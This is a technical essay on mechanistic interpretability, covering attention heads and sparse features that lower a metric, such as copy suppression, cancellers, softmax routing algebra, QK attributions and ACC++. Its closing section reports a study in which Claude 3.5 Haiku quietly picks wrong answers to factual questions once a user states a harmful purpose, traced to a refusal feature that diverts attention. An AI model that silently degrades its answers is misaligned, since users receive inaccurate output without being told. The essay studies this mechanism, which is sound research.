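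A model might give copied tokens a probability of 0.6 when only 40 per cent of them are right. A head that lowers their logits by 0.81 reduces that probability to 0.4. The log-loss then rises by 0.41 in the 40 per cent of cases where the copy is right and falls by 0.41 in the other 60 per cent, so it falls by 0.08 on average. With log-probability as the metric, the head's score is +0.08 over all the text. On a test built only from cases where the copy is right, its score would be −0.41.

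The measured benefit is smaller. In the published version of the paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) report that removing the head's direct effect raises the average loss on OpenWebText by about 0.010, from about 3, so the head's score on ordinary text is about +0.01. Removing that effect also turned GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits the calculation above.

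This is an average over many gains and losses. Head 10.7 hurt almost as many completions as it helped. Most heads in the last three layers hurt more than a quarter of completions, and heads 8.10 and 9.5 hurt the majority even though they helped on average. A negative score on a narrow set of prompts is therefore unsurprising, even for a head that is useful overall.

### The same heads on true and false statements

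If head 10.7 suppresses copying in general, its score should turn positive when the copied word is wrong. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used such prompts, including "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 Small ranked the copied falsehood above the fact in 96 per cent of 10,000 cases. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together supplied about 70 per cent of the attention heads' direct support for the fact. They did so by lowering the logit of "Google", without specifically raising that of "Apple". The replication *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) found the same pattern. When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of factual answers fell from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent. When they instead multiplied the heads' attention to the false word by five, the share rose to about 50 per cent.

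The heads suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is true. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested another explanation of these results, that the heads suppress only false statements, by putting the true answer in the first sentence. If that explanation were right, strengthening the heads would do no harm in this case. But GPT-2 Small's right answers fell below 90 per cent when the researchers strengthened the heads' attention fivefold, and below 70 per cent when they strengthened it tenfold.

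They also don't supply the fact that replaces the copy. When the first sentence was false and the strengthening was tenfold, GPT-2 Small gave the right answer in 71 per cent of cases where the subject contained that answer, but in only 23 per cent of the others.

| Text | Token whose logit head 10.7 lowers | Sign of the head's score |
|---|---|---|
| IOI prompt | the right name | negative |
| False statement, then the same sentence to complete | the false word | positive |
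| True statement, then the same sentence to complete | the right word | negative |
| Ordinary web text | copied words, right or wrong | slightly positive |

The sign in the third row is inferred from a test in which Campregher and colleagues strengthened heads 10.7 and 11.10 together but did not remove them.

### Where else copy suppression occurs, and how it develops

Other models contain similar heads. McDougall and colleagues compared heads on IOI and on repeated sequences of random tokens. On the repeated sequences, induction heads predict the next token by copying what followed the earlier occurrence, and a few "anti-induction" heads weaken that prediction. Heads that suppressed the right name on IOI also tended to suppress the repeated token, in several families of models with up to about 6 billion parameters. In the larger 7 and 13 billion parameter Llama-2 models, copy suppression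 on ordinary text was weaker, and the heads did not divide into positive and negative groups on IOI. We therefore can't assume that copy suppression explains a negative score in a larger model.

McDougall and colleagues leave open why these heads develop. The heads might correct general overconfidence, crude copying by earlier layers, or a tendency to repeat the current token in models that use the same matrix to read and write tokens.

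Training records give some support to the second idea. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed Pythia models through training and found an early period when the models preferred the repeated name on IOI. At step 2,000, the model with 160 million parameters ranked the right name above the wrong one on only 31.7 per cent of prompts. They selected heads that seemed to cause this and replaced their outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name. On new prompts, this raised the logit difference by 0.18 to 0.80 across four models, so these groups of heads had negative scores. When the researchers changed the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads supported the new name instead, which shows that they copy it.

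Suppression came later. In the 160-million-parameter model, the head that eventually suppressed the repeated name most gave that name less than 1 per cent of its attention at this early stage. Across three sizes of model, replacing the corresponding head's early weights with its final ones recovered 35 to 68 per cent of the later improvement in logit difference.

The 160-million-parameter model's loss on ordinary text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, even though its IOI performance was below chance for part of that time. This is consistent with copying being useful in general and harmful on IOI. But many other parts of the model improved over the same steps, so the copying heads may not have caused the fall in loss.

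### A weaker role on a task about coloured objects

A negative head can also have a positive score on IOI itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found one such head, 19.1, in the larger GPT-2 Medium. Like head 10.7, it lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to, but it attends to the second "John" and so lowers the logit of the wrong name. It contributed more to the logit difference than any other head.

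Merullo and colleagues then examined the head in a second task. After a worked example, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. Head 19.1 still lowered the logits of the words it attended to, but it contributed only about 1 per cent of the logit difference. It gave most of its attention to the first token of the prompt, and typically less than 5 per cent to the relevant colour words.

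The low score reflects where the head attends and is weak evidence of what its output could do. When Merullo and colleagues forced the head to divide its attention between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 78.1 per cent. They had to know the right answer to do this, so the experiment doesn't describe the model's normal behaviour, but it does show that someone who studied only coloured objects would have missed most of the head's use.

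### Writers and cancellers in in-context learning

More recent evidence comes from in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Earlier researchers had combined the outputs of selected heads into a "function vector", which can make a model carry out the task without the examples. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang of the IOI study) examined whether all such heads support the right answer.

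Each prompt gave four labelled pairs of digits and then an unlabelled fifth pair, as in "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,". The hidden rule is that the label is A when the digits sum to more than 7, so the answer is A. Wang used three Pythia models and two families of rules. "Hierarchical" rules compare the digits with each other, or compare the digits or their sum with a threshold. "Modular" rules depend on whether the sum is divisible by a given number.

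Wang classified each head by changing the rule in the examples and measuring how much of the resulting change in the model's preference passed directly through that head. "Writers" moved the preference towards the right answer by at least 5 per cent of the total change, and "cancellers" moved it away by at least 5 per cent. There were 54 writers and 27 cancellers across the six combinations of model and rule family, counting a head twice if it appeared in both families. Wang then set each group's output to zero on 500 new prompts. The metric is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The table shows the metric before removal minus the metric after, which reverses the signs of the published effects.

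| Rules and model | Writers' score | Cancellers' score | Accuracy, intact model | Accuracy without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | +0.25 | −0.29 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | +0.56 | −0.16 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | +0.32 | −0.15 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | +0.39 | −0.16 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | +0.99 | −0.21 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | +0.49 | −0.13 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

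Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the first row, removing both groups together left the metric almost unchanged, so a combined score near zero can hide two large effects.

The groups also attend to different parts of the prompt. Writers gave 34 to 52 per cent of their attention to the labels in the examples, and cancellers gave 9 to 17 percentage points less. Cancellers gave 15 to 29 per cent of their attention to the formatting comma and space, compared with 4 to 17 per cent for writers. But the digits and labels still supplied most of the direct effect for 20 of the 27 cancellers. The strongest canceller in each combination directly lowered the metric by 0.14 to 0.22. When Wang kept that head's attention weights fixed but shuffled the content they applied to, 52 to 83 per cent of this negative effect disappeared. The suppression therefore depends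 on the content the head attends to and is not just a fixed bias.

The gains in accuracy warrant some caution because the intact models did only slightly better than random guessing. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with averages instead of zeros, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +7.4 points. Replacing the writers' outputs with averages also raised accuracy on the modular rules, from 54.6 to 63.4 per cent in the 1B model, even though it lowered the average metric.

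Wang also tested whether the cancellers help on other tasks. In the 410M model, removing the hierarchical-rule cancellers lowered the logit of the right answer on antonym questions by 1.56, so that group has a large positive score on that task. The modular-rule cancellers had no clear effect on antonyms, and both groups had negative scores on questions about capital cities. These results are good evidence that the sign of a group's score can reverse between tasks, but much weaker evidence of a general benefit, because neither task is a substitute for measuring the loss on ordinary text.

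### Whether the evidence carries over to single features

Nearly all of these results concern whole heads, and a head can combine features with different roles. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the joint output of all the heads in a layer and measured how much of each feature's direction came from each head. They inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and estimated that at least 90 per cent of the heads have several unrelated roles. A head that lowers the average loss may therefore write some features that raise it.

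Single heads show this kind of variation. In the false-statement prompts, Campregher and colleagues found that head 24.5 of Pythia-6.9B favours the false word when the answer is a place and the true word when the answer is a language. Its average effect over all the prompts is close to zero.

Copy suppression also appears at the level of features. Kissane and colleagues found a family of features related to it in GPT-2 Small. The condition $p > q$ applies to such a feature, but only over the texts on which it is active. For example, a feature that lowers the logit of "Mary" whenever "Mary" is a likely repetition reduces the average loss if the model would otherwise be overconfident in "Mary" on those texts, whatever the rest of the head does. The same condition applies to suppression neurons.

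### Negative components with no known benefit

The argument from training is weaker for features than for heads. A feature shares its weights with many others, so a harmful feature may persist because the same weights also produce useful features. The argument also applies only to text like the training data, and an artificial prompt may cause behaviour that training had little chance to correct.

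Two examples of harm in the coloured-objects task look like plain error. Three heads help on IOI by steering later heads away from the wrong name, but they slightly hurt here, and replacing their outputs improved the logit difference by about 1 to 3 per cent. Their use on IOI does not explain this harm, which Merullo and colleagues attribute to a noisy signal, because the heads respond to all the colour words instead of only the wrong ones. Head 19.15 usually helps by copying colours to the output, but it responds too strongly to "brown", sometimes even when the word occurs only in the worked example. This caused a large share of the model's errors.

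## How a feature that redirects attention gets a negative score

The three heads that steer other heads on IOI and slightly hurt GPT-2 Medium's performance on coloured objects act mainly by changing where later heads attend. A single feature can do the same. Its direct effect on the logits can be zero while its attribution score is large and negative, because it makes a later head attend to the wrong token and copy the wrong information.

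### From features to attention scores

A head chooses its tokens in two steps. The QK circuit gives every token an attention score, which is a different quantity from a feature's attribution score. Softmax then turns the attention scores into weights that add up to 1. For a head working at the final position, with residual stream $x_q$, the attention score of token $j$ is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\; x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_j ,$$

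where $d$ is the length of the head's query and key vectors. This expression is linear in each of the two streams separately. Writing both streams as sums of SAE features therefore gives a sum over pairs of features:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_i \sum_k f_i(x_q)\, f_k(x_j)\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_k \;+\; \text{terms with the constants and error terms.}$$

Each pair consists of a query feature, active at the position that attends, and a key feature, active at the token that may receive attention. The factor $v_i^\top W_{QK} v_k$ depends only on the head's weights and the two directions. Where it is negative, the pair lowers the attention score. Altogether, query feature $i$ adds

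$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\, f_i(x_q)\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

to the attention score of token $j$.

The weights are $a_j = e^{s_j} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$, so adding the same amount to every attention score doesn't change the weights. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) separates the part of the attention scores that depends on the attending token but not on any particular key, and finds that it is usually close to uniform across positions, so softmax removes it. A query feature can therefore have large terms in the sum above without affecting where the head attends.

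### From attention scores to the metric

Let $c_j$ be the amount that the head would add to the metric if it gave all its attention to token $j$. For a late head that writes straight to the logits, $c_j$ is the direct effect of $W_O W_V x_j$ on the logit difference. The head's actual contribution is the weighted average

$$\bar c = \sum_k a_k c_k .$$

Raising one attention score raises that token's weight and lowers all the others, since the weights must add up to 1. The derivative of softmax is

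$$\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial s_j} = a_k\,(\mathbb{1}[k=j] - a_j),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[k=j]$ is 1 if $k$ and $j$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial s_j} = \sum_k c_k\, a_k\,(\mathbb{1}[k=j] - a_j) = a_j c_j - a_j \sum_k a_k c_k = a_j\,(c_j - \bar c).$$

The slope of the metric is the token's present weight times the gap between its contribution and the average. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derived the same expression for the training loss, where the sign has the opposite meaning because a positive slope means harm. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) equates the gap with the "advantage" in reinforcement learning, which measures how much better one choice is than the average choice under the current policy.

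A query feature usually changes many attention scores together. Its first-order effect through the head is

$$\hat A_i = \sum_j \Delta_j\, a_j\,(c_j - \bar c).$$

This is the part of the attribution-patching estimate that passes through the head's attention, with zero as the replacement value and normalisation held fixed. It is the attention-weighted covariance between how much the feature raises each token's attention score and how much each token helps the metric. The result is negative when the feature shifts attention towards tokens that help less than average. The formula does not depend on the feature's direct effect on the logits.

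### A two-token example

Suppose a Name Mover Head in the IOI task can attend only to "Mary" and "John". Attending fully to "Mary" would add 3 to the logit difference, and attending fully to "John" would subtract 3. If the two attention scores are equal, the head splits its attention evenly between the names and contributes nothing to the logit difference.

Now a query feature adds 2 to John's attention score. The weights become

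$$a_{\text{Mary}} = \frac{1}{1+e^2} \approx 0.12, \qquad a_{\text{John}} = \frac{e^2}{1+e^2} \approx 0.88,$$

and the head's contribution falls to $3 \times 0.119 - 3 \times 0.881 \approx -2.28$. Removing the feature would bring it back to 0, so the feature's exact attribution score is −2.28. Direct logit attribution gives the same feature a score of 0. Attribution patching gives −1.26, with the right sign but too small a size, because the slope flattens as attention concentrates on one token.

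The same change in attention can produce different scores, depending on what the head would copy from each token. In each row of the table, the head starts by attending equally to two tokens.

| What the feature does | What full attention to each token would add | Head's contribution without the feature | With the feature | Exact attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to the wrong name's attention score | right name +3, wrong name −3 | 0 | −2.28 | −2.28 |
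| Subtracts 2 from the right name's attention score | right name +3, wrong name −3 | 0 | −2.28 | −2.28 |
| Adds 2 to a neutral token's attention score | right name +3, neutral token 0 | 1.50 | 0.36 | −1.14 |
| Adds 2 to a weaker supporting token's attention score | right name +3, other token +1 | 2.00 | 1.24 | −0.76 |
| Adds 2 to both attention scores | right name +3, wrong name −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 2 to the wrong name's attention score, in a negative head | right name −3, wrong name +3 | 0 | +2.28 | +2.28 |

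Raising John's attention score has the same effect here as lowering Mary's by the same amount, because only the difference between the two scores matters. The effects differ when a third, neutral token is present. If all three tokens start with equal attention scores, adding 2 to John's gives the feature an attribution score of −2.04, while subtracting 2 from Mary's gives −1.21, because some of the attention Mary loses goes to the neutral token.

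A feature can get a negative score without moving attention to a rival answer. If it moves attention from "Mary" to a neutral token, such as a comma or the first token of the text, the head carries less of the right name to the output. If the head had been attending to "John" instead, moving its attention to the neutral token would have given a score of +1.14. The score can also be negative when the feature moves attention to a token that contributes to the right answer, if that token contributes less than the one that lost attention, as in the row with contributions of +3 and +1.

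### The sign flips in a negative head

A negative head lowers the logit of the token it attends to, so directing its attention to "John" raises the logit difference. To predict the sign of a steering feature's score, we need to know both where each affected head attends and what it writes.

GPT-2 Small contains an example. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes the model's weight matrices into small components and traces what makes head 11.10, one of the negative heads, attend to "Mary" from the final "to". The most important query-side components concern prepositions and verbs, and the most important key-side component concerns names. Ablating these components shifted the head's attention, which confirms that they steer it. The strongest inputs to the query-side components came from head 8.6, through the same S-Inhibition signal that steers the Name Mover Heads.

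That signal should therefore have effects of both signs on the logit difference. Suppose that it adds 2 to Mary's attention score in a Name Mover Head with contributions of +3 and −3, and also in a negative head with contributions of −2 and +2. It gains 2.28 through the Name Mover Head and loses 1.52 through the negative head, so its total score is +0.76. If the negative head's output were twice as strong, the total would be −0.76, although the signal would still be steering both heads towards the right name. (The sum assumes that the heads do not affect each other. Head 10.7, whose attention follows the model's current prediction, does respond to earlier heads.)

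### What frozen attention leaves out

Several attribution methods record the attention weights on one run and then hold them fixed, so they would give every steering feature in the table a score of zero. With the weights frozen at 12 and 88 per cent, the head in the two-token example contributes −2.28 whether or not the query feature is present.

The best-known case is the attribution graph, introduced at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). It replaces the MLP layers with transcoder features and draws an edge from one feature to another, weighted by the first feature's activation times its linear influence on the second. The method freezes attention patterns and normalisation scales so that these influences are exactly linear. The input to each feature is then the sum of its incoming edges, which makes attribution well defined. Because the attention patterns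 are frozen, the graph includes the information that heads move between positions through their OV circuits, but not how the model computes the attention patterns.

One of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts introduces "The National Digital Analytics Group" and breaks off after the first letter of its acronym, which the model completes with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it mainly affects attention. For another prompt, "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connected "Sally" features directly to the "Sally" logit, without showing how the model picked that token to copy. The researchers found many prompts on which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless". They also prune their graphs to the nodes with the most influence on the output, so a feature that acts only on attention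 patterns is likely to be left out.

The missing effect also changes how the remaining features look. In the two-token example, frozen attention gives the content read at "Mary" a score of +0.36 and the content read at "John" a score of −2.64. A graph would therefore show strong features for "John" supporting the wrong answer, but omit the feature that shifted attention to "John". With equal attention, the content read there would have contributed only −1.5. A reader could mistake misdirected attention for ordinary support for a competing answer.

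Features on the key side are harder still, because they can change both what a head reads and how much attention the token gets. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) separates the two effects for a model that attends over the outputs of its earlier layers. The algebra carries over to attention over tokens:

$$\nabla_{x_j} m = \underbrace{a_j\, \nabla_{x_j} c_j}_{\text{direct value}} + \underbrace{a_j\,(c_j - \bar c)\, \nabla_{x_j} s_j}_{\text{routing feedback}} .$$

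Here the gradient $\nabla_{x_j} c_j$ involves only the OV circuit, and freezing attention keeps only the direct-value term. That term and the attention term can have opposite signs. Suppose a feature at "John" raises the token's content value from −3.5 to −3, but also adds 2 to the token's attention score. The head contributes −0.25 without the feature and −2.28 with it, so the feature's exact score is −2.03. With attention frozen, the score is +0.44, because only the small improvement in content remains.

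Ordinary ablation does not have this problem, because attention patterns can change on the second run. Standard attribution patching also includes the routing term, but only to first order. Freezing attention is still common because it is tractable. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generation model, treats attention probabilities as constants and leaves their causes to future work. It notes that earlier circuit tracing in language models had the same limitation.

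### QK attributions

Anthropic's remedy was to apply the sum over pairs of features to real attention heads. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (July 2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, multiplied out the query and key sides, and ranked the terms by size. They call these terms QK attributions. Together with the bias and error terms, they sum exactly to the attention score, apart from adjustments for normalisation and for position-encoding methods that alter the QK matrix.

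Knowing why a head attended somewhere is useful only if the head matters for the answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculated "head loadings", the share of each edge in the graph that each head carries. For a source feature with activation $f_s$ and direction $v_s$, and a target feature with activation $f_t$ and direction $v_t$, head $h$ contributes

$$f_s\, f_t\,\big(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\big)\, a^h ,$$

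where $a^h$ is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's. Transcoder graphs make this difficult because the number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Placing SAE features at every layer cuts each route down to a single head. In exchange, attributions through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question.

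In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the QK attributions showed that the relevant heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. To check this, the researchers weakened the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the input to the QK circuits of roughly 3 to 10 per cent of heads. The content available for copying stayed the same, but Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. With "Sally" as the target, these features have a positive score because they draw attention to it, and a feature that drew attention away from it would have a negative score.

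Kamath and colleagues found negative interactions between features when a model answered a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. "Concordance" heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance" heads do so when they clash. Yellow and banana features together raised the attention score in concordance heads and lowered it in discordance heads, while red and banana features did the reverse. On the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature on the query side of these heads. Attention moved from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The added red signal therefore has a negative effect, through the QK circuit, on the logit of "Yes" minus that of "No". Later work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a refusal feature that lowers attention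 to the correct answer through the same kind of negative interaction.

### Why inhibition is still hard to find

A QK attribution explains one attention score, but the attention pattern depends on how all the scores compare. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that explaining why a head attended to one token may require explaining why it ignored the others. Their method calculates the negative terms at every position, but it can't automatically pick out the important ones, so someone has to inspect them by hand.

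In the two-token example, a feature that subtracts 2 from the attention score of "Mary" makes the head attend to "John". Someone who inspected only the terms for "John" could miss this feature, because it appears only in the terms for "Mary", which the head now mostly ignores. In a prompt of a thousand tokens, the inhibitory effect might have occurred at any token other than the one the head attends to. A term's size alone doesn't reliably show its effect, because a term that is the same at every position cancels out in the softmax. To connect a QK attribution to the metric, we also need the factor $a_j(c_j - \bar c)$, which accounts for the competition between tokens and what the head would copy from each.

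Another decomposition makes some misplaced attention easier to see. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) compared query and key vectors when a chosen property matched and when it didn't, and used the difference to find the directions in which a head represents that property. In one task, a language model read which object was in which box and then had to name the box containing, say, the jam. Some heads matched boxes by their order in the list, some by the object's identity, and some by both. When Lee and colleagues divided one head's attention scores between these two properties, some of the score from order went to one wrong box and some of the score from identity went to another. Such errors can be hard to notice after softmax. The two properties didn't explain all of the scores, and the method works only for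 properties that researchers choose in advance.

Other researchers have changed the model or its replacement so that there are fewer interactions to inspect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further to use fewer attention connections. In a prompt about opposites, five key–query pairs in late layers carried 80 per cent of the absolute attribution from a cluster of "large" features to the "small" logit, and the researchers could measure how every other feature affected those five pairs. The same analysis of the ordinary model gave a much more complicated circuit. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers a public tool for Qwen3-1.7B, built by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. The tool replaces both attention and MLP layers with sparse features, and lists the pairs of query and key features behind each attention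 feature.

### Competition between tokens in ACC++

Attention-causal communication (ACC) is a method for finding the signals that were necessary for an attention head to attend strongly to one token in a specific instance. The original version, in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025), replaced softmax with "relative attention", which is the chosen token's attention score minus the average score of all the other tokens. Relative attention is linear, so it is easy to divide among causes, but it gives all the other tokens equal weight.

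Suppose a head has ten tokens, with attention scores of 5 for the chosen token, 4 for a close competitor and −5 for each of the remaining eight. The chosen token's attention weight is 73 per cent. A signal that lowers the scores of the eight low-scoring tokens by another 5 raises relative attention by 4.4 but leaves the weight at 73 per cent. A signal that lowers the close competitor's score by 5 raises relative attention by only 0.6 but increases the weight to 99.7 per cent.

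Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, replaced this approximation in a new version, ACC++, which attributes the attention weight itself. They first split the head's QK matrix by singular value decomposition into pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side. A candidate signal is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. If signal $i$ adds $C_{ij}$ to the attention score of token $j$, its attribution for the weight on token $w$ is

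$$\text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_w(t)\,\Big(C_{iw} - \sum_j C_{ij}\, p_j(t)\Big)\, dt ,$$

where $p_j(t)$ are the attention weights after multiplying all the attention scores by $t$. This is integrated gradients, starting from uniform attention. The subtracted sum is the signal's average effect on all the tokens, so a signal that raises every attention score equally gets zero.

In the two-token example, the formula for attention on "John" gives 0.38 to a signal that adds 2 to John's attention score, which is exactly the rise in John's weight from 0.50 to 0.88. It gives the same value to a signal that subtracts 2 from Mary's score. A signal that inhibits a competing token therefore appears in the ranking without anyone having to search Mary's terms, which is the main advantage over QK attributions here. Both values are positive because the formula measures attention to "John", which both signals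 increase. Multiplying 0.38 by the difference between the two tokens' contributions, −3 − 3 = −6, recovers the attribution score of −2.28.

After ranking the signals, ACC++ removes them from the top until the weight falls below a threshold, which is a constant between 1.5 and 2.5 divided by the number of available tokens. It then repeats the search on the components that sent those signals. On IOI, the average circuit had 154 edges in GPT-2 Small, down from 639 under ACC, and 215 in Gemma-2 2B, down from 7,086. The two methods' circuits overlapped with previously published ones to a similar degree. The handling of softmax cannot explain the whole reduction, because ACC++ also defines its candidate signals more narrowly.

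ACC++ explains attention that occurred. Its greedy search selects signals that support this attention and leaves out those that oppose it, so for negative features it matters which attention is traced. If a feature moved a head's attention from "Mary" to "John", tracing the little attention left on "Mary" would mostly identify signals that support attention to "Mary". An investigator would need to trace the attention on "John" instead. ACC++ also uses components and directions instead of SAE features, and it does not trace what caused an MLP layer's signal.

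Its results on IOI suggest how a steering signal's score could change sign with the wording of a prompt. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right name comes second. Four heads in GPT-2 Small mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final token. Name Mover Head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, the signal that head 9.9 receives at the final token is markedly different. It has negative cosine similarity to the one in the first case, and the labels refer to more general patterns of repetition. If the matching "second item" signals were also active in this case, they would draw the head's attention to the wrong name. The same signal would then have a positive score for one order of names and a negative score for the other.

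## Experiments on features that change where heads attend

The most direct evidence that a single feature can make a model answer incorrectly by changing where heads attend comes from multiple-choice questions. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often picks the wrong option when the user states a harmful purpose, and they traced most of the effect to one refusal feature. Their explanation depends on how the model normally picks the right option.

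### How the model normally picks an option

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B".

In the proposed mechanism, earlier layers copy the letter "B" onto the tokens of "1945", where a "correct answer" feature is also active. At the end of the prompt, another feature signals that the model needs to give a multiple-choice answer. This query feature and the "correct answer" key feature together raise the attention score of "1945" in a small group of heads. Those heads then copy the letter to the end of the prompt, which leads later heads to attend to option B. The constant term on the query side also interacts with the "correct answer" feature, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even when the prompt doesn't call for a choice.

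Kamath and colleagues checked this by weakening the "correct answer" feature on option B and tracking the model's answer. In some runs, they also strengthened the feature on option A or C. They treat the results as confirmation of the mechanism. They could not fully explain how the model computes the feature, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

### Why a stated harmful purpose lowers accuracy

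The Anthropic study, from November 2025, used 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. The model answered every question correctly without the statements, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent (62 of 129) when they were included.

Guessing between two options would give about the same result. A model that always withheld the right answer would score close to zero, so the figure fits interference with the choice better than a policy of always answering wrongly. However, the average alone cannot rule out that the model consistently withheld the right answer on about half of the questions. The base model, before post-training, still scored 100 per cent with the harmful statements. The researchers leave open whether post-training created the mechanism or extended an existing one to new situations.

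They tested three hypotheses about the errors:

- **The model still represents the right answer as correct.** The researchers added up the activation of the "correct answer" feature over each option. With a harmful statement, the total for the right option fell, but it remained higher than the total for the wrong option on about 93 per cent of questions. By this measure, the model usually still recognised the right answer.
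- **Heads still select the right answer, and a later layer reverses the choice.** In that case, the answer-selection heads would go on attending mainly to the right option. Instead, they often attended to the wrong one and carried it forward, so the problem arises before or within these heads.
- **Refusal features stop the heads from attending to the right answer.** The interactions between "correct answer" and "need an answer" features were still present and still positive. But refusal features at the query position also interacted negatively with features for harmful content at the key positions. The two options then received similar attention, and the wrong one often came out slightly ahead.

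In a broad collection of text, one refusal feature is active where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative, so the researchers call it "refuse and redirect". It interacted strongly and negatively with "harm detection" features. The researchers had also expected a negative interaction with the "correct answer" feature, but that interaction was negligible.

The researchers judged the size of these interactions by comparing them with the QK interactions of 1,000 random pairs of key and query features in a typical answer-selection head. The interaction between "refuse and redirect" and "harm detection" was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean of the random pairs. The normal interaction, between "need an answer" and "correct answer", was far above the mean.

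### How the interference could work, and what steering changed

The refusal feature's negative interaction with harm features can explain why the right option loses attention only if the harm features are more active on that option. If they were equally active on both options, the refusal feature would lower both attention scores by the same amount, and softmax would leave the attention weights unchanged. A stronger harm signal on the right option is plausible, since that option contains the information that would help the user.

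Suppose the normal mechanism adds 2 to the right option's attention score. The harm features have a total activation of 3 on the right option and 1 on the wrong one, and the refusal feature lowers an option's attention score by 1 for each unit of harm activation on that option. The table compares this invented example with the accuracy the researchers measured.

| Condition | Right option's attention score | Wrong option's attention score | Attention to the right option | Measured accuracy |
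|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful purpose stated | 2 | 0 | 88% | 100% |
| Harmful purpose stated | −1 | −1 | 50% | 48.1% |
| Refusal feature suppressed | 2 | 0 | 88% | 93% |
| Harm feature strengthened on the wrong option, from 1 to 3 | −1 | −3 | 88% | 81% |
| Harm feature weakened on the right option, from 3 to 1 | 1 | −1 | 88% | no consistent recovery |

Suppressing the refusal feature with negative steering, which subtracts a multiple of the feature's direction from the model's activations, restored accuracy to 93 per cent. Changing only the query input to a subset of heads in the middle layers had the same result. This is better evidence for the attention mechanism, because it doesn't alter the content those heads copy or the feature's other routes to the output. Attention in the answer-selection heads also moved back towards the right option.

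The 93 per cent matches the share of questions on which the "correct answer" feature still favoured the right option. The remaining errors may therefore come from questions on which the feature favoured a wrong option, although the matching percentages do not prove that these were the same questions.

Strengthening "harm detection" on the wrong option restored accuracy to 81 per cent. In the example, this works because the refusal feature now lowers the wrong option's attention score as well. This edit had to cover more layers than the change to the refusal feature, including earlier ones, so it could also have affected the answer in other ways.

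The main gap in the explanation is that weakening the identified harm feature did not consistently help in the model. In the example, weakening the harm signal on the right option works as well as strengthening it on the wrong one. The researchers suggest that several features across many layers carry the harm signal. If so, strongly adding one feature could make an option look harmful, but weakening one would leave the others in place. They also found that the error terms of their feature decomposition interact with the refusal feature in ways they have not yet explained.

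The study covers one model and a small set of questions, and the researchers describe it as preliminary. They found hints of the same mechanism elsewhere. When users list medical symptoms, the model typically declines to diagnose and recommends a doctor, and a feature for users listing symptoms also interacts negatively with "refuse and redirect" in these heads. The researchers saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one.

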